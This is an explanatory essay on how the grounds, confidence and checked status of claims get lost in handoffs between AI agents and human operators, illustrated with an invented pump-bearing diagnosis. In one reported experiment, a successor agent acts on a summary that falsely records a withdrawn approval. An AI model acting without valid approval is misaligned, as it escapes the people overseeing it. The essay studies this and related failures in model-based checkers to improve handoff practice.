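# Passing on the grounds and confidence of a claim in handoffs between AI agents and human operators

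## What a handoff transfers and what can be lost

A handoff is the transfer of a task, with its information and the responsibility for it, from a sender to a receiver. British sources usually call it a "handover". Nurses hand patients to the next shift, and control-room crews hand over a running plant. Software agents built on language models now also pass unfinished work to one another and to people. Much of the information in a handoff consists of claims, such as "the pump bearing is worn". Before acting on a claim, the receiver needs to know what it is based on, how sure the sender was and whether anyone has checked it, but a claim can easily arrive without this information.

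The older definitions of a handoff come from medicine and heavy industry. AHRQ's *Tool: Handoff*, a training page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, covers the transfer of authority and responsibility as well as information. That information includes the degree of certainty about a patient, "such as whether a diagnosis has been confirmed". The sender stays responsible until the receiver acknowledges the handoff. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, defines a handoff as "a transfer and acceptance" of responsibility (quoted in AHRQ PSNet's *Inadequate hand-off communication*, 2018). By that definition, a message nobody has accepted is not yet a handoff. HSE, the British regulator of workplace safety, adds that incoming staff should cross-check the information as they take over. In 1983 a failure of communication between shifts at the Sellafield nuclear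 site led to the release of highly radioactive liquor into the sea, and the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster found that a failed shift handover was one of the many causes.

Writers on software agents tend to use "handoff" more narrowly. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) defines it as one agent condensing its findings into a brief note and another agent, which has had none of the experience itself, continuing from the note alone. This definition omits responsibility and acknowledgement. It may be adequate for two programs working on the same job, but it leaves out a good deal when the receiver is a person who will answer for the result.

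### Why the next agent often sees only a summary

A language model is a program that takes in a text and produces a continuation. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model outputs a request, such as a query to a sensor database. The surrounding software runs the query and adds the result to the text, which the model then takes in to produce its next request, until the job ends. This text, called the context, contains all the information the model has gathered during the job. The context has a maximum length, and models recall a given detail less accurately from a long context than from a short one.

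Long jobs therefore require choosing what to keep. A common method is compaction, in which the model summarises its context shortly before reaching the limit and work resumes in a new context that begins with the summary. In the experiments in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026), the new context started with only the standing instructions and the summary. It didn't include the user's original request, so the model knew the task only from the summary.

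Another answer is for a lead agent to divide the work among sub-agents, each with a clean context. A sub-agent may process tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before it reports back. According to Anthropic, it often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, while the detailed working stays with the sub-agent.

Some builders deliberately keep agents' contexts separate. In *Agentic4PDM*, Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2026) describe a system for diagnosing faults in bearings and motors in which every agent starts with a fresh context containing only its own inputs and the outputs of earlier agents. They argue that leftover reasoning from one task dilutes the context of the next and can quickly degrade performance, especially in the small, locally run models they use. A single shared context would also soon reach its limit and need frequent summarising,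 which costs money and takes time.

When an agent delegates work to another company's agent, the other agent's reasoning may be hidden by design. Agent2Agent (A2A), a shared protocol for delegating work between agents, treats the receiving agent as opaque. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the delegating agent does not see the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. It can follow the state of the task and collect the output. If the output is a diagnosis, the delegating agent receives the grounds for it only if the other agent included them in the output.

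Larger context windows will not eliminate the summary, because it saves money, keeps the next agent's attention on its own task and lets firms cooperate without opening their systems. The practical question is therefore what the summary should include.

### The pump

In an invented example, a process plant runs a pump with one vibration sensor, mounted on the bearing housing, and a standby pump next to it. At 21:10 a monitoring agent reads 9 millimetres per second from the sensor, above the plant's alarm limit of 7. It passes the reading to a diagnosing agent, which assigns a probability of 0.70 to a worn bearing, 0.20 to a faulty sensor and 0.10 to all other causes together. Nobody has taken a second reading or inspected the sensor and its cable. A summarising agent then writes the handoff note, the message that the receiver gets, for the shift that starts at 22:00. Its line about the pump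 is "pump bearing worn". The night operator must decide whether to swap the pump, which means starting the standby and taking the running pump out of service.

The three agents and the operator form a chain, each working from what the one before passed on. This is close to existing practice. *Industrial Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, describes maintenance agents that combine vibration, acoustic, infrared and log data, use diagnostic tools and recommend repairs. It also describes inspection robots that write their own reports. The analyst agents of Nguyen and colleagues name several candidate faults, grade each as high, medium or low confidence, and attach the observations for and against it. The diagnosing agent at the pump does much the same, but with numbers instead of grades.

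The 0.20 for a faulty sensor is realistic. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that less than 20% of alarms from computerised monitoring systems count as informative. Interviews with analysts at two large process industries in northern Sweden and at an equipment supplier identified four improvements, one of which was fewer false alarms, particularly those due to cable and sensor faults. An alarm alone would therefore hardly justify 0.70 confidence in a diagnosis, and an operator who knows how such systems perform would want to see what other evidence the diagnosing agent had.

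The remaining 0.10 covers the many other causes that can make a pump vibrate even when its bearing is good. *Pump Vibration & Troubleshooting Strategies, Part 1* (2023), from the Hydraulic Institute, an American pump industry body, lists several, including imbalance, misalignment, rubbing, and hydraulic causes such as cavitation, in which vapour bubbles form in the liquid and collapse.

### The terms

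A claim's *warrant* is the set of observations and inferences that justify it. For the worn bearing, the warrant includes the reading of 9 millimetres per second and the agent's reasons for preferring wear to the other explanations. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) defines warrant formally and separates how a statement arrived from why anyone should believe it. Recording a guess in the official shift log, for example, does not make it better supported.

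*Provenance* is the record of where a claim came from and what happened to it on the way. Here it would run from the sensor at 21:10 through the monitoring, diagnosing and summarising agents to the note. *PROV-DM* (2013), the World Wide Web Consortium's general model for such records, calls provenance crucial in deciding whether to trust information. Provenance helps with that decision but cannot settle it, because an operator might know every step by which a diagnosis reached her and the diagnosis could still rest on a weak inference.

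*Confidence* is how probable the sender thinks the claim is, expressed in words or as a number. The diagnosing agent's confidence in the worn-bearing diagnosis is 0.70.

The operator can take that number at face value only if the agent is well *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often its claims prove true. For example, about seventy of every hundred faults to which it gives 0.70 should turn out to be real. One pump can't show whether the agent is well calibrated. Even if the bearing proves sound tonight, 0.70 may have been a fair estimate, since it left a 30% chance of that outcome.

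The *verification status* of a claim is whether it has been checked, by whom or what, and against what. The claim that the bearing is worn is unchecked. Health records have a separate field for this status. The values permitted by HL7 (2024), a standards body for health data, are unconfirmed, provisional, differential, confirmed, refuted and entered in error. "Differential" marks one of a set of competing diagnoses, which fits the worn bearing at 21:10.

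Confidence and verification status are easy to confuse, and a receiver who confuses them will make mistakes. An agent can be 0.95 sure of something nobody has checked, while a technician can check something with a crude test and become only slightly surer of it. A high confidence number therefore doesn't show that anyone has checked the claim. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar distinction in their software, which assigns a fault class to every signal and separately records whether that answer passed the system's final checks. A user who sees only the fault class can't tell whether the answer passed.

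By 22:00, the worn bearing has become the plant's *working diagnosis*, the explanation that people are acting on and that later evidence may overturn.

### What the note left out

"Pump bearing worn" preserves the leading explanation and nothing more. The summarising agent dropped:

- the confidence of 0.70;
- the rival explanations, a faulty sensor at 0.20 and other causes at 0.10;
- the reading of 9 millimetres per second, the alarm limit of 7 and the time, 21:10;
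- the fact that a single sensor supplied the evidence;
- the fact that nobody had taken a second reading or looked at the sensor and its cable;
- the origin of the diagnosis, an agent's inference from vibration data and not an inspection of the bearing.

The operator received the claim intact, and it is probably true, but the operator can't tell how probable it is. The same three words could have come from a fitter who was holding the bearing or from an agent that thought wear slightly more likely than not, and reading the note more carefully won't show which.

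The difference changes what she should do. If the bearing is certainly worn, she only has to decide how soon to swap the pump. If there is a one in five chance that the sensor is at fault, she can first do a simpler check by holding a portable vibration meter against the housing. A normal reading would make the fixed sensor the most likely fault, and a swap would have taken a healthy pump out of service. If the meter also shows about 9 millimetres per second, and that rules out a faulty sensor, the remaining 0.80 of probability divides between the other two explanations in the same proportion as before. The worn bearing rises to 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875 and the other causes to 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125.

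She could go further by checking the raw vibration signal over time. According to *Pump Vibration & Troubleshooting Strategies, Part 2* (2023), this signal can confirm or give insight into bearing faults, cavitation and rubbing, but it often looks messy and takes a trained eye to read. She would probably need to phone an analyst to interpret it.

She may not always need to check first. If the standby is ready and a bearing failure is likely to injure someone, 0.70 may be ample reason to swap the pump at once, but it may not be if the standby is under repair. In both cases, the decision depends on figures that existed at 21:10 and did not reach her.

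The pump's note is invented, but the same pattern occurs in real systems. Liu found that notes between agents keep conclusions but lose the observations behind them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, found that tightly compressed summaries keep the facts but weaken the short phrases that qualify them, among which they count "not confirmed". Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, report that firm requirements also turned into mere caveats on the way.

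### Three kinds of handoff

Who sends and who receives makes a difference to what goes missing and to what the receiver can do about it.

An agent that takes over from another agent has the text and often no one to question. After compaction, the predecessor's context is gone, and the successor reads the summary as its own notes, often without any person having seen it. In one of Chu's test runs, an approver agreed to a renaming at step 1 and withdrew his approval at step 3, but the summary still listed him as having approved it, subject to a condition. The successor went ahead with the renaming in two of four reruns, and in none of four when Chu replaced that sentence with neutral filler. The false part of the summary was a verification status, a check that no longer held. However, an agent can read a long record quickly if its builders keep one and give it access, so how little an agent-to-agent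 note contains is partly a decision about cost.

That remedy mostly fails when an agent hands off to a human. The night operator cannot read tens of thousands of tokens of working at the start of a shift, and she may have a dozen other lines in the note to deal with. But unlike the agents, she can walk to the pump, listen to it, take a reading by hand or ring the fitter who last opened it. She also takes on the responsibility, and AHRQ's guidance would give her the chance to ask questions before she does. She cannot question a summarising agent that finished its run an hour ago unless someone has built the system to allow it, so the note has to answer the obvious questions in advance.

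When humans hand information to agents, the problem is usually what they leave out. A technician who writes "bearing noisy" knows whether she heard the noise herself or was told about it by a colleague, and the next technician might guess. An agent that retrieves the entry months later has only those two words. It also may not know who has authority over what. Chu traced 42 summaries that contained false permissions in simulated office and coding tasks, and half followed a remark by someone who had no authority to approve anything.

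Agents in industry depend on human entries like these. The system that Löwenmark and colleagues built uses analysts' annotations and maintenance work orders in place of labelled fault data, which plants seldom have. In the pump example, this can turn an agent's diagnosis into evidence for later diagnoses. Suppose the operator trusts the note, swaps the pump and logs "pump swapped, bearing worn". Her entry looks like a human finding, although it rests on the same single sensor as the note. The next time the vibration rises, a diagnosing agent may retrieve the entry as a past case of bearing wear and raise its confidence above 0.70.

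## Sorting what a claim rests on before passing it on

An entry such as "pump swapped, bearing worn" misleads later readers because it mixes something the operator did with something an agent told her. To keep these apart she has to sort her grounds before she writes, and so does every agent earlier in the chain. Four kinds of ground cover most handoffs: the sender observed something, computed it from observations, inferred it, or took it from someone else's report. At the pump, the summarising agent could have sorted its material like this:

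| Statement | Ground | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration at the housing was 9 millimetres per second at 21:10 | Observed, by one sensor | The sensor or its cable |
| Vibration was 2 millimetres per second over the alarm limit | Computed from the reading and the limit of 7 | The reading, or the limit in the settings |
| The bearing is probably worn | Inferred by the diagnosing agent | The reading, or the agent's reasoning |
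| The diagnosing agent put wear at 0.70 | Reported to the summarising agent | The copying. The report can be accurate and the diagnosis still wrong |

What a claim rests on depends partly on who is sending it. The claim that the bearing is worn is an inference for the diagnosing agent but a report for the summarising agent, which never examined the vibration data. For the operator, the whole note is a report. Each sender should therefore keep the original label, because repeating an inference adds no evidence for it.

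### Warrant as observations and rules

Romanchuk and Bondar, writing in January 2026, give a strict version of this sorting. They write the warrant of a proposition P as a pair:

warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩

A claim's warrant consists of the observations that support the claim and the inference rules that lead from those observations to it. The warrant becomes stronger if it gains observations or validated rules. A rule is validated when someone has established its correctness externally, as with a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. A language model's output does not count as a validated rule. Greater confidence or a better argument does not strengthen the warrant if the observations and validated rules stay the same.

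Nobody has validated the reasoning behind the worn-bearing diagnosis, so by this standard its warrant is weak, whatever number the agent attaches to it.

*Semantic laundering* is their name for what happens when a weakly warranted claim passes through a tool, an interface or another model and comes out with strong status, although no new observation or validated rule has been added. In their medical example, a language model packaged as an "expert" tool suggests pneumonia and amoxicillin as a hypothesis with 0.65 confidence. The surrounding software records this as an observation, which allows the system to assert it without qualification.

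The cause is a labelling habit. In ReAct, a common agent design, everything a tool returns enters the context as a tool result, so a sensor reading and another model's opinion carry the same label. Romanchuk and Bondar would sort tools into three classes:

- An *observer*, such as a sensor or a database query, returns the state of the world. Its results may count as observations.
- A *computation*, such as sorting or filtering, transforms observations by fixed rules. Its results may count too.
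- A *generator*, such as a language model, produces new propositions. Its results may not count as observations.

These classes match the first three rows of the table, but they classify the tool, which does not determine the basis for the content it returns. Under these classes, a query to the plant's maintenance log is an observer, yet it can return "pump swapped, bearing worn", which began as a model's inference. The query establishes only that the log contains the entry. A sender therefore needs a field for the origin of stored content, in addition to a label for the tool that fetched it.

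### The proof that agents license themselves

Romanchuk and Bondar go on to argue that circular justification is inevitable in common agent software. They make three assumptions:

1. The outputs of agents and of tools are propositions of one type, and the software treats them as interchangeable.
2. The software accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever the tool's class.
3. The software gives each proposition a status, such as fit to assert or only to state conditionally, and propositions from language models may influence that status.

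In the proof sketch, one model produces p₁, "the bearing is worn". It then calls an expert tool containing a second model, which takes in p₁ and returns p₂, "the diagnosis is correct". By assumption 2, p₂ becomes an observation, and by assumption 3, it then counts toward whether the system may assert p₁. But p₂ has the same type as p₁ and, they add, comes from the same epistemic process. One model's output has therefore raised the status of another's without anyone inspecting the pump. They conclude that a stronger second model would not help, and that using models to judge models is "structurally unsound" unless the software separates the classes.

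The sketch establishes that such software cannot distinguish a diagnosis someone has tested from one that a second model has only endorsed. "Inevitable" is a much stronger claim. Two propositions, p₁ and p₂, can have the same type without coming from the same process. The statements of two witnesses are also propositions of one type, but a court can learn something from the second witness if she saw the event from another window. Whether a second model's verdict is evidence depends on how often that model is wrong and whether it is wrong in the same cases as the first. Romanchuk and Bondar hold that their result cannot be validated statistically, but this part of it can be measured.

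### What a second check is worth

Suppose a second program listens to the pump through its own microphone. In earlier trials it flagged 80% of worn bearings and, falsely, 20% of sound ones, and its mistakes had nothing to do with faults in vibration sensors. Tonight it flags the pump. Of 100 pumps with a 0.70 diagnosis, about 70 have worn bearings and the program flags 56 of them. It also flags 6 of the other 30. Bayes' rule gives the share of flagged pumps whose bearings are worn:

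P(worn | flag) = (0.70 × 0.80) / (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.90

Without a flag, the probability would have fallen to 0.14 / 0.38, or about 0.37. The flag is evidence of wear because the program is four times as likely to flag a worn bearing as a sound one. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the program is a language model.

The microphone's recording is a new observation, and Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that this is what mattered. But something has to interpret the recording, and their scheme rates a language model's interpretation as weak in every case. They could accommodate the 0.90 by accepting measured error rates as a form of validation, which seems a small change.

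Their argument does better when a second agent only rereads the sensor log. The log contains the same 9 millimetres per second whether the bearing is worn or the sensor is faulty, so the second agent approves the diagnosis with the same probability, x, in either case. The x cancels:

(0.70 × x) / (0.70 × x + 0.30 × x) = 0.70

Many real checks fall between these cases. For example, a program might analyse the raw signal from the existing sensor. It flags 80% of worn bearings and 20% of pumps that vibrate for other reasons, but a faulty sensor also produces a flag 80% of the time. A flag then raises the probability of a worn bearing to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.16 + 0.02), or about 0.76.

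The result for rereading also assumes that the first agent drew the right conclusion from the log. A second reader might notice if the first agent had used the alarm limit for a different pump. Mathematics is the extreme case, because the problem contains all the information needed and a checker can only examine the reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a language-model checker that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If those rates held for diagnoses, the checker's approval would raise confidence in a diagnosis from 0.70 to about 0.85. A second model may also have learned something relevant in training that the first did not. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) treats this as a further source of evidence. A sender can fairly report such a check as a review of the reasoning, but not as a test of the bearing.

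A checker's error rates need to be measured on the model and task at hand. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) reports experiments in which one model, Mistral-7B, accepted about 71% of wrong answers. Even if a checker like that approved every correct diagnosis, its approval would raise confidence in a diagnosis only from 0.70 to 0.77. If nobody has measured the error rates, the receiver has no sound way to turn "a second model agreed" into a number.

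### Models that fail together

Separate checkers can still make the same mistakes. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for "false agreement". Under the formula, two checkers that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them if their errors are independent, and almost 10% if the correlation between their errors is 0.36.

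One remedy is to choose a checker from a different model family, but the evidence is mixed. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models judge one another's solutions to nine sets of problems. Checkers from another family improved the results most and self-checks least. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the ones it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same fixed statements and took the verdicts from the models' internal states. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the states. The tasks differ, so the results need not conflict. A model from another developer is probably the better choice of checker, but the sender shouldn't call the check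 independent for that reason alone.

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. For k judges with average error correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

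k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Unanimity was therefore good evidence, contrary to what one would expect from Romanchuk and Bondar's argument, but much weaker evidence than nine independent votes.

Better models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, add that models adopt a wrong answer more readily when they were already prone to give it, so a checker prone to the same errors as the sender is less likely to object to them.

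A different kind of check can then be more useful than another opinion. In a test of citation checking, *HALLMARK* (2026) identified thirty false references that two language models both missed, and suggested looking them up in an outside database. For the pump, the equivalent check is a reading from the portable vibration meter.

### One source counted several times

Suppose three agents reread the log and approve the diagnosis, and the summarising agent treats each approval as an independent check that approves 80% of correct diagnoses and 20% of wrong ones. It starts from odds of 7 to 3 and multiplies by four three times, reaching 448 to 3, a probability above 0.99. The evidence is still one reading from one sensor. This double counting can happen without any agent misreporting what it found.

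The receiver cannot reliably tell from two matching reports whether one is a copy of the other. Bara proves this with a simple case in which two reports agree, each is right with probability 0.70, and the starting odds are even. If one report is a copy of the other, the probability that they are right is 0.70. If their errors are independent, it is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845. The reports look identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only their content can give the right answer in both. Only someone who knows where the reports came from can say which probability applies, and that is usually the sender.

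Bara also tested the effect with a small language model that read invented memos about company revenue and estimated the total. A program then combined the estimates as though they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true total 95% of the time. The range contained it in 94.0% of cases with one report, but in only 26.3% with 32 reports on the same memo. When 16 reports came from 16 separate memos, the range contained the true total in 92.7% of cases, so the number of reports alone did not cause the drop.

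Spotting duplicates by their wording didn't work. Bara fed the reports to a program that grouped similar ones and counted each group as a source. Changing only the style of the explanations changed its count by 1.4 sources on average, while quadrupling the true number of sources changed it by 0.04. The experiment used one model and one kind of document, and the change of style was a deliberate stress test, so the results don't give a failure rate for working systems. These limits don't apply to the proof about identical reports.

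It would be a mistake, though, to ignore every report after the first. Rereading a source can average out reading errors. If σ² is the variance of the source's own error, ν² the variance of a reader's error and γ the correlation between readers' errors, the average of m readings has variance

σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν² / m

Only the last term shrinks as m grows. Bara estimated γ at 0.72. Going from one reading to 32 lowered the measured variance only from 9,177 to 7,510. If the reading errors had been independent, it would have fallen to about 2,700.

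A receiver told to count each source once can therefore discard real evidence. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built cases in which two sources issued three reports each and the correct probability was known exactly. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth one report if they were copies, 1.7 if their errors had a correlation of 0.3, and three if their errors were independent. When told to count each source once, two strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did so almost perfectly. In the cases with independent errors, this moved their answers further from the correct probability than without the instruction.

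A sender should therefore say which observation each supporting report comes from and how the reports could differ. A receiver can make a sensible estimate from "Three agents agree, all from the 21:10 reading", whereas "Confirmed by three agents" may lead them to the 0.99 estimate.

### Does the receiver inherit the sender's warrant?

The three classes of tool don't cover a fitter's word or a colleague's log entry. Philosophers call such reports testimony and disagree about what a hearer gets from them. Burge (1993), in *Content Preservation*, begins with Descartes's point that at the end of a long deduction we no longer see all the intermediate links and only remember having gone through them. Burge holds that memory keeps the earlier result available without adding a premise, and that accepting another person's word works in a similar way. He writes, in a passage Malmgren quotes in *Is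 There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, that such a process "adds no force to a justification or entitlement". On his view, a hearer may rely by default on the rationality of her source and accept what she understands unless she has reason to doubt it.

Graham's *Transferring Knowledge* sets out the standard view that speakers transfer knowledge to hearers. On this view, a hearer comes to know something by accepting a statement only if the speaker knows it. An agent that is 70% confident that the pump's bearing is worn does not know that it is, so on the standard view nobody further down the chain can come to know it merely by accepting the agent's note.

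The wording of a claim such as "Pump bearing worn" doesn't show what the claim rests on. It has the form of a standard assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that a standard assertion expresses full belief, unlike a guarded statement such as "I am pretty sure that p". *Normative Admissibility Framework for Agent Speech Acts* (Romanchuk, 2026) proposes rules under which an agent's grounds would determine whether it may assert something or only state it conditionally.

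In *Learning from Words*, Lackey (2008) rejects the idea that knowledge from testimony must be transmitted. According to Zimmerman's (2008) review, Lackey shows that we can learn facts from people who don't believe what they are saying, provided their statements are reliable, so their reliability as believers doesn't matter. A review in Philosophy Now, also titled *Learning from Words*, describes her view as a middle ground on which the hearer also needs appropriate reasons for believing what she hears.

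Lackey's account suits agents better than Burge's. Burge's default of accepting what one is told depends on a rational source, and in *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory* (1997) he bases it on a conceptual relation between assertion, reason and truth. It is hard to say whether a language model's output stands in that relation, and a night operator can't be expected to work that out before deciding about a pump. On Lackey's account, she can ask how often this agent's diagnoses have proved right without taking a view on what the agent believes.

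She therefore needs her own reasons, though she needn't repeat the diagnosis to get them. The agent's past accuracy on similar pumps would be one, and the 21:10 reading, together with the state of the sensor, would be another. Burge is still right that passing a claim along adds no force to it. Romanchuk and Bondar add that a claim can lose force on the way, because interpretation doesn't automatically keep it connected to what would make it true. An agent that took the diagnosis from another agent should report which agent made it and from what data, since the next receiver will need the same reasons.

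## Stating how sure the sender is

The night operator can judge the diagnosing agent by its past accuracy only if the agent stated its confidence each time, in a form that someone could later compare with what the fitters found. The form also affects what she can do tonight. These four notes report the same diagnosis:

| Form | Note on the pump | What the operator still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Bearing probably worn | How probable, and what else it could be |
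| One number | Bearing worn, 0.70 | What else it could be |
| Ranked list | Worn bearing 0.70, faulty sensor 0.20, other causes 0.10 | Why the sensor is in doubt |
| Reason and test | Bearing probably worn. Single sensor, not inspected. Check with portable meter | How probable each explanation is |

If the portable meter rules out a faulty sensor, she can use the ranked list to raise the probability of a worn bearing to 0.875, as before. She can't work out the new probability from 0.70 alone, because she doesn't know how much of the remaining 0.30 was assigned to a faulty sensor. It could be anywhere from 0.70, if none of it was, to 1, if all of it was.

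The recipient can act only on the reason for the uncertainty and the suggested test. The sender can add both to the list in a message of under twenty words: "Worn bearing 0.70, faulty sensor 0.20, other causes 0.10. Single sensor, not inspected. Check with portable meter." The extra words seem worth including with any claim that somebody will act on.

The operator must also be able to tell what a confidence number refers to. The survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) records what each uncertainty signal concerns and whose uncertainty it expresses, because both can change as the signal is passed on. The summarising agent might be 0.95 sure that it copied the diagnosis correctly. If its note ends with "confidence 0.95", the operator will naturally read that as confidence in the diagnosis of the bearing.

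### How doctors and students express doubt

People rarely use the fuller forms unprompted. In *Implicit expression of uncertainty*, Gärtner, Berberat and colleagues (2020) listened to German medical students handing over simulated patients and sorted the words that made a statement sound weaker ("maybe" an abscess) or firmer (a "definite" sign of infection). They left out open admissions such as "I was unsure" because they were studying doubt that a listener might miss.

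Two years later, Gärtner, Prediger and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency of medical students' language expressing implicit uncertainty in simulated handovers*, counted such words. Each of 87 final-year students saw three patients played by actors and handed them over to another student. The 261 handovers contained 1,879 weakening expressions and 1,505 strengthening ones. Only 246 of these 3,384 expressions (about 7%) pointed to a source, such as a confirming test or the patient's own account. Another 301 marked something as missing, such as a pending test result. The largest groups, which included words such as "maybe" and "nothing", changed how firm a statement sounded without giving grounds for it.

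Firm words were a poor guide to how sure a student was. Students used the most weakening words and the most strengthening words about the same three patients. For an angry man with abdominal pain, for example, they used 434 weakening words and 323 strengthening ones. They used the fewest of both about the two patients they most often diagnosed correctly. The counts aren't adjusted for length, so the students may have just talked longer about the difficult cases.

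Harendza, Bacher and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit expression of uncertainty in medical students*, went back to the same recordings and divided them into 6,358 steps of reasoning. Students strengthened their words more often than they weakened them when reporting what they had done or found, but weakened them more often when saying what should follow from it. This pattern is sensible, but it is unknown whether the receiving students noticed it.

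Doctors given identical evidence vary considerably in how much uncertainty they express to patients. Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024), in *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, gave 36 hospital doctors four written cases and asked what they would tell a typical patient. In one case the most likely diagnosis was irritable bowel syndrome, which no test could confirm. About half the doctors (53%) mentioned the alternatives they had considered, while the rest named only the most likely diagnosis. Half presented that diagnosis as definite, and one said it might be wrong. In a case of severe headache, 39% mentioned how reliably a scan detects bleeding, and one doctor said outright that the scan could miss a bleed.

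Most of the doctors told the headache patient when to come back, but 77% did so without mentioning that they might have missed something. The equivalent at the pump would be writing "check with portable meter" without saying why, and an operator on a busy shift might well skip the check.

Many of the doctors wanted to spare the patient anxiety, or thought that admitting doubt would lose them the patient's trust. Others expected openness to reassure people. These doctors were addressing an imagined patient, and a technician has less reason to shield a colleague on the night shift from worry. But people also fear looking incompetent to colleagues, and Harendza and colleagues blame this fear for much of doctors' silence about uncertainty. If a form requires everyone to give a probability, giving one no longer looks like an admission of incompetence.

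Listeners also vary in how they interpret expressions of doubt. The 2022 study by Gärtner and colleagues cites research in which radiologists and primary care doctors disagreed about how much doubt the phrases in radiology reports expressed. It also cites an experiment in which students who received a "hypothesis" in a handover were more anxious than students who received a "diagnosis" for the same patient.

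### Likelihood and the strength of the evidence

American intelligence agencies have tried to fix what the words mean. ODNI's *ICD 203*, the directive on analytic standards from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ties each term to a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
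| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale the worn bearing is "likely". The faulty sensor, at 0.20, sits on the border between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and either label may discourage the operator from checking it, though they should. The ranges are also too wide for calculation. For example, if a second instrument flags the pump, and it is four times as likely to flag a worn bearing as a sound one, the probability of a "likely" worn bearing rises to anywhere from 0.83 to 0.94. A sender who has a number loses nothing by printing it next to the word. The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main report series in 1976, according to the CIA, but the standards that ODNI approved in January 2015 still use words with ranges.

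The directive also tells analysts to keep likelihood separate from what it calls "confidence". Likelihood concerns the event and corresponds to the diagnosing agent's 0.70. "Confidence" describes the basis for the judgement, which is closer to its warrant. An example in CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* shows why. A briefer estimating whether a foreign country will lengthen the runways at an airfield may say "probably" even though he has almost no evidence and the country perhaps hasn't decided yet. Another analyst could use the same word after months of careful observation.

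A second rating, for the quality of the evidence, can be useful when the operator has time to check before acting. If she must decide at once, the probability is enough, because a good probability already takes the quality of the evidence into account. Suppose an agent gives a 0.70 probability that a pump has worn bearings. It might do so because of one uninspected sensor, or because seven in ten pumps of this type and age turned out to have them. A reading with the portable meter could overturn the sensor-based estimate in a minute, but it would tell her less about the estimate based on similar pumps.

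A rating of "high" or "low" confidence is a clumsy way to convey this. National Intelligence University reports that senior readers were confused when a likelihood and a confidence level appeared in the same sentence, and the directive forbids that combination. Guidance within the intelligence community also differed somewhat on how to set the levels. All of it stressed the quality of the sources, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Maintenance agents that grade each fault as high, medium or low confidence can cause the same confusion, because a reader can't tell whether the grade describes the fault or the evidence. The agents can avoid this by stating the evidence directly, as in "single sensor, not inspected".

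The reason should be short, though, because a full page of reasoning about the bearing might leave the operator surer than the agent was. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be right. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging its accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones.

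### When a claim depends on several steps

Suppose that a conclusion depends on four steps, each of them necessary and each right with probability 0.9. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four steps are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

The probability that the conclusion is right is 0.9 if every step fails on the same cases, but only 0.6 if no two steps fail on the same case. The last agent may report 0.9 in all three situations and be right about its own step. A receiver who takes 0.9 as the probability that the conclusion is right could be badly misled.

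*UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found this weakness in working systems. Teams of agents often answered more accurately than a single model, but the usual methods of estimating uncertainty became less reliable when applied to the team's final answer. The paper measures reliability by AUROC, the chance that a method assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1.

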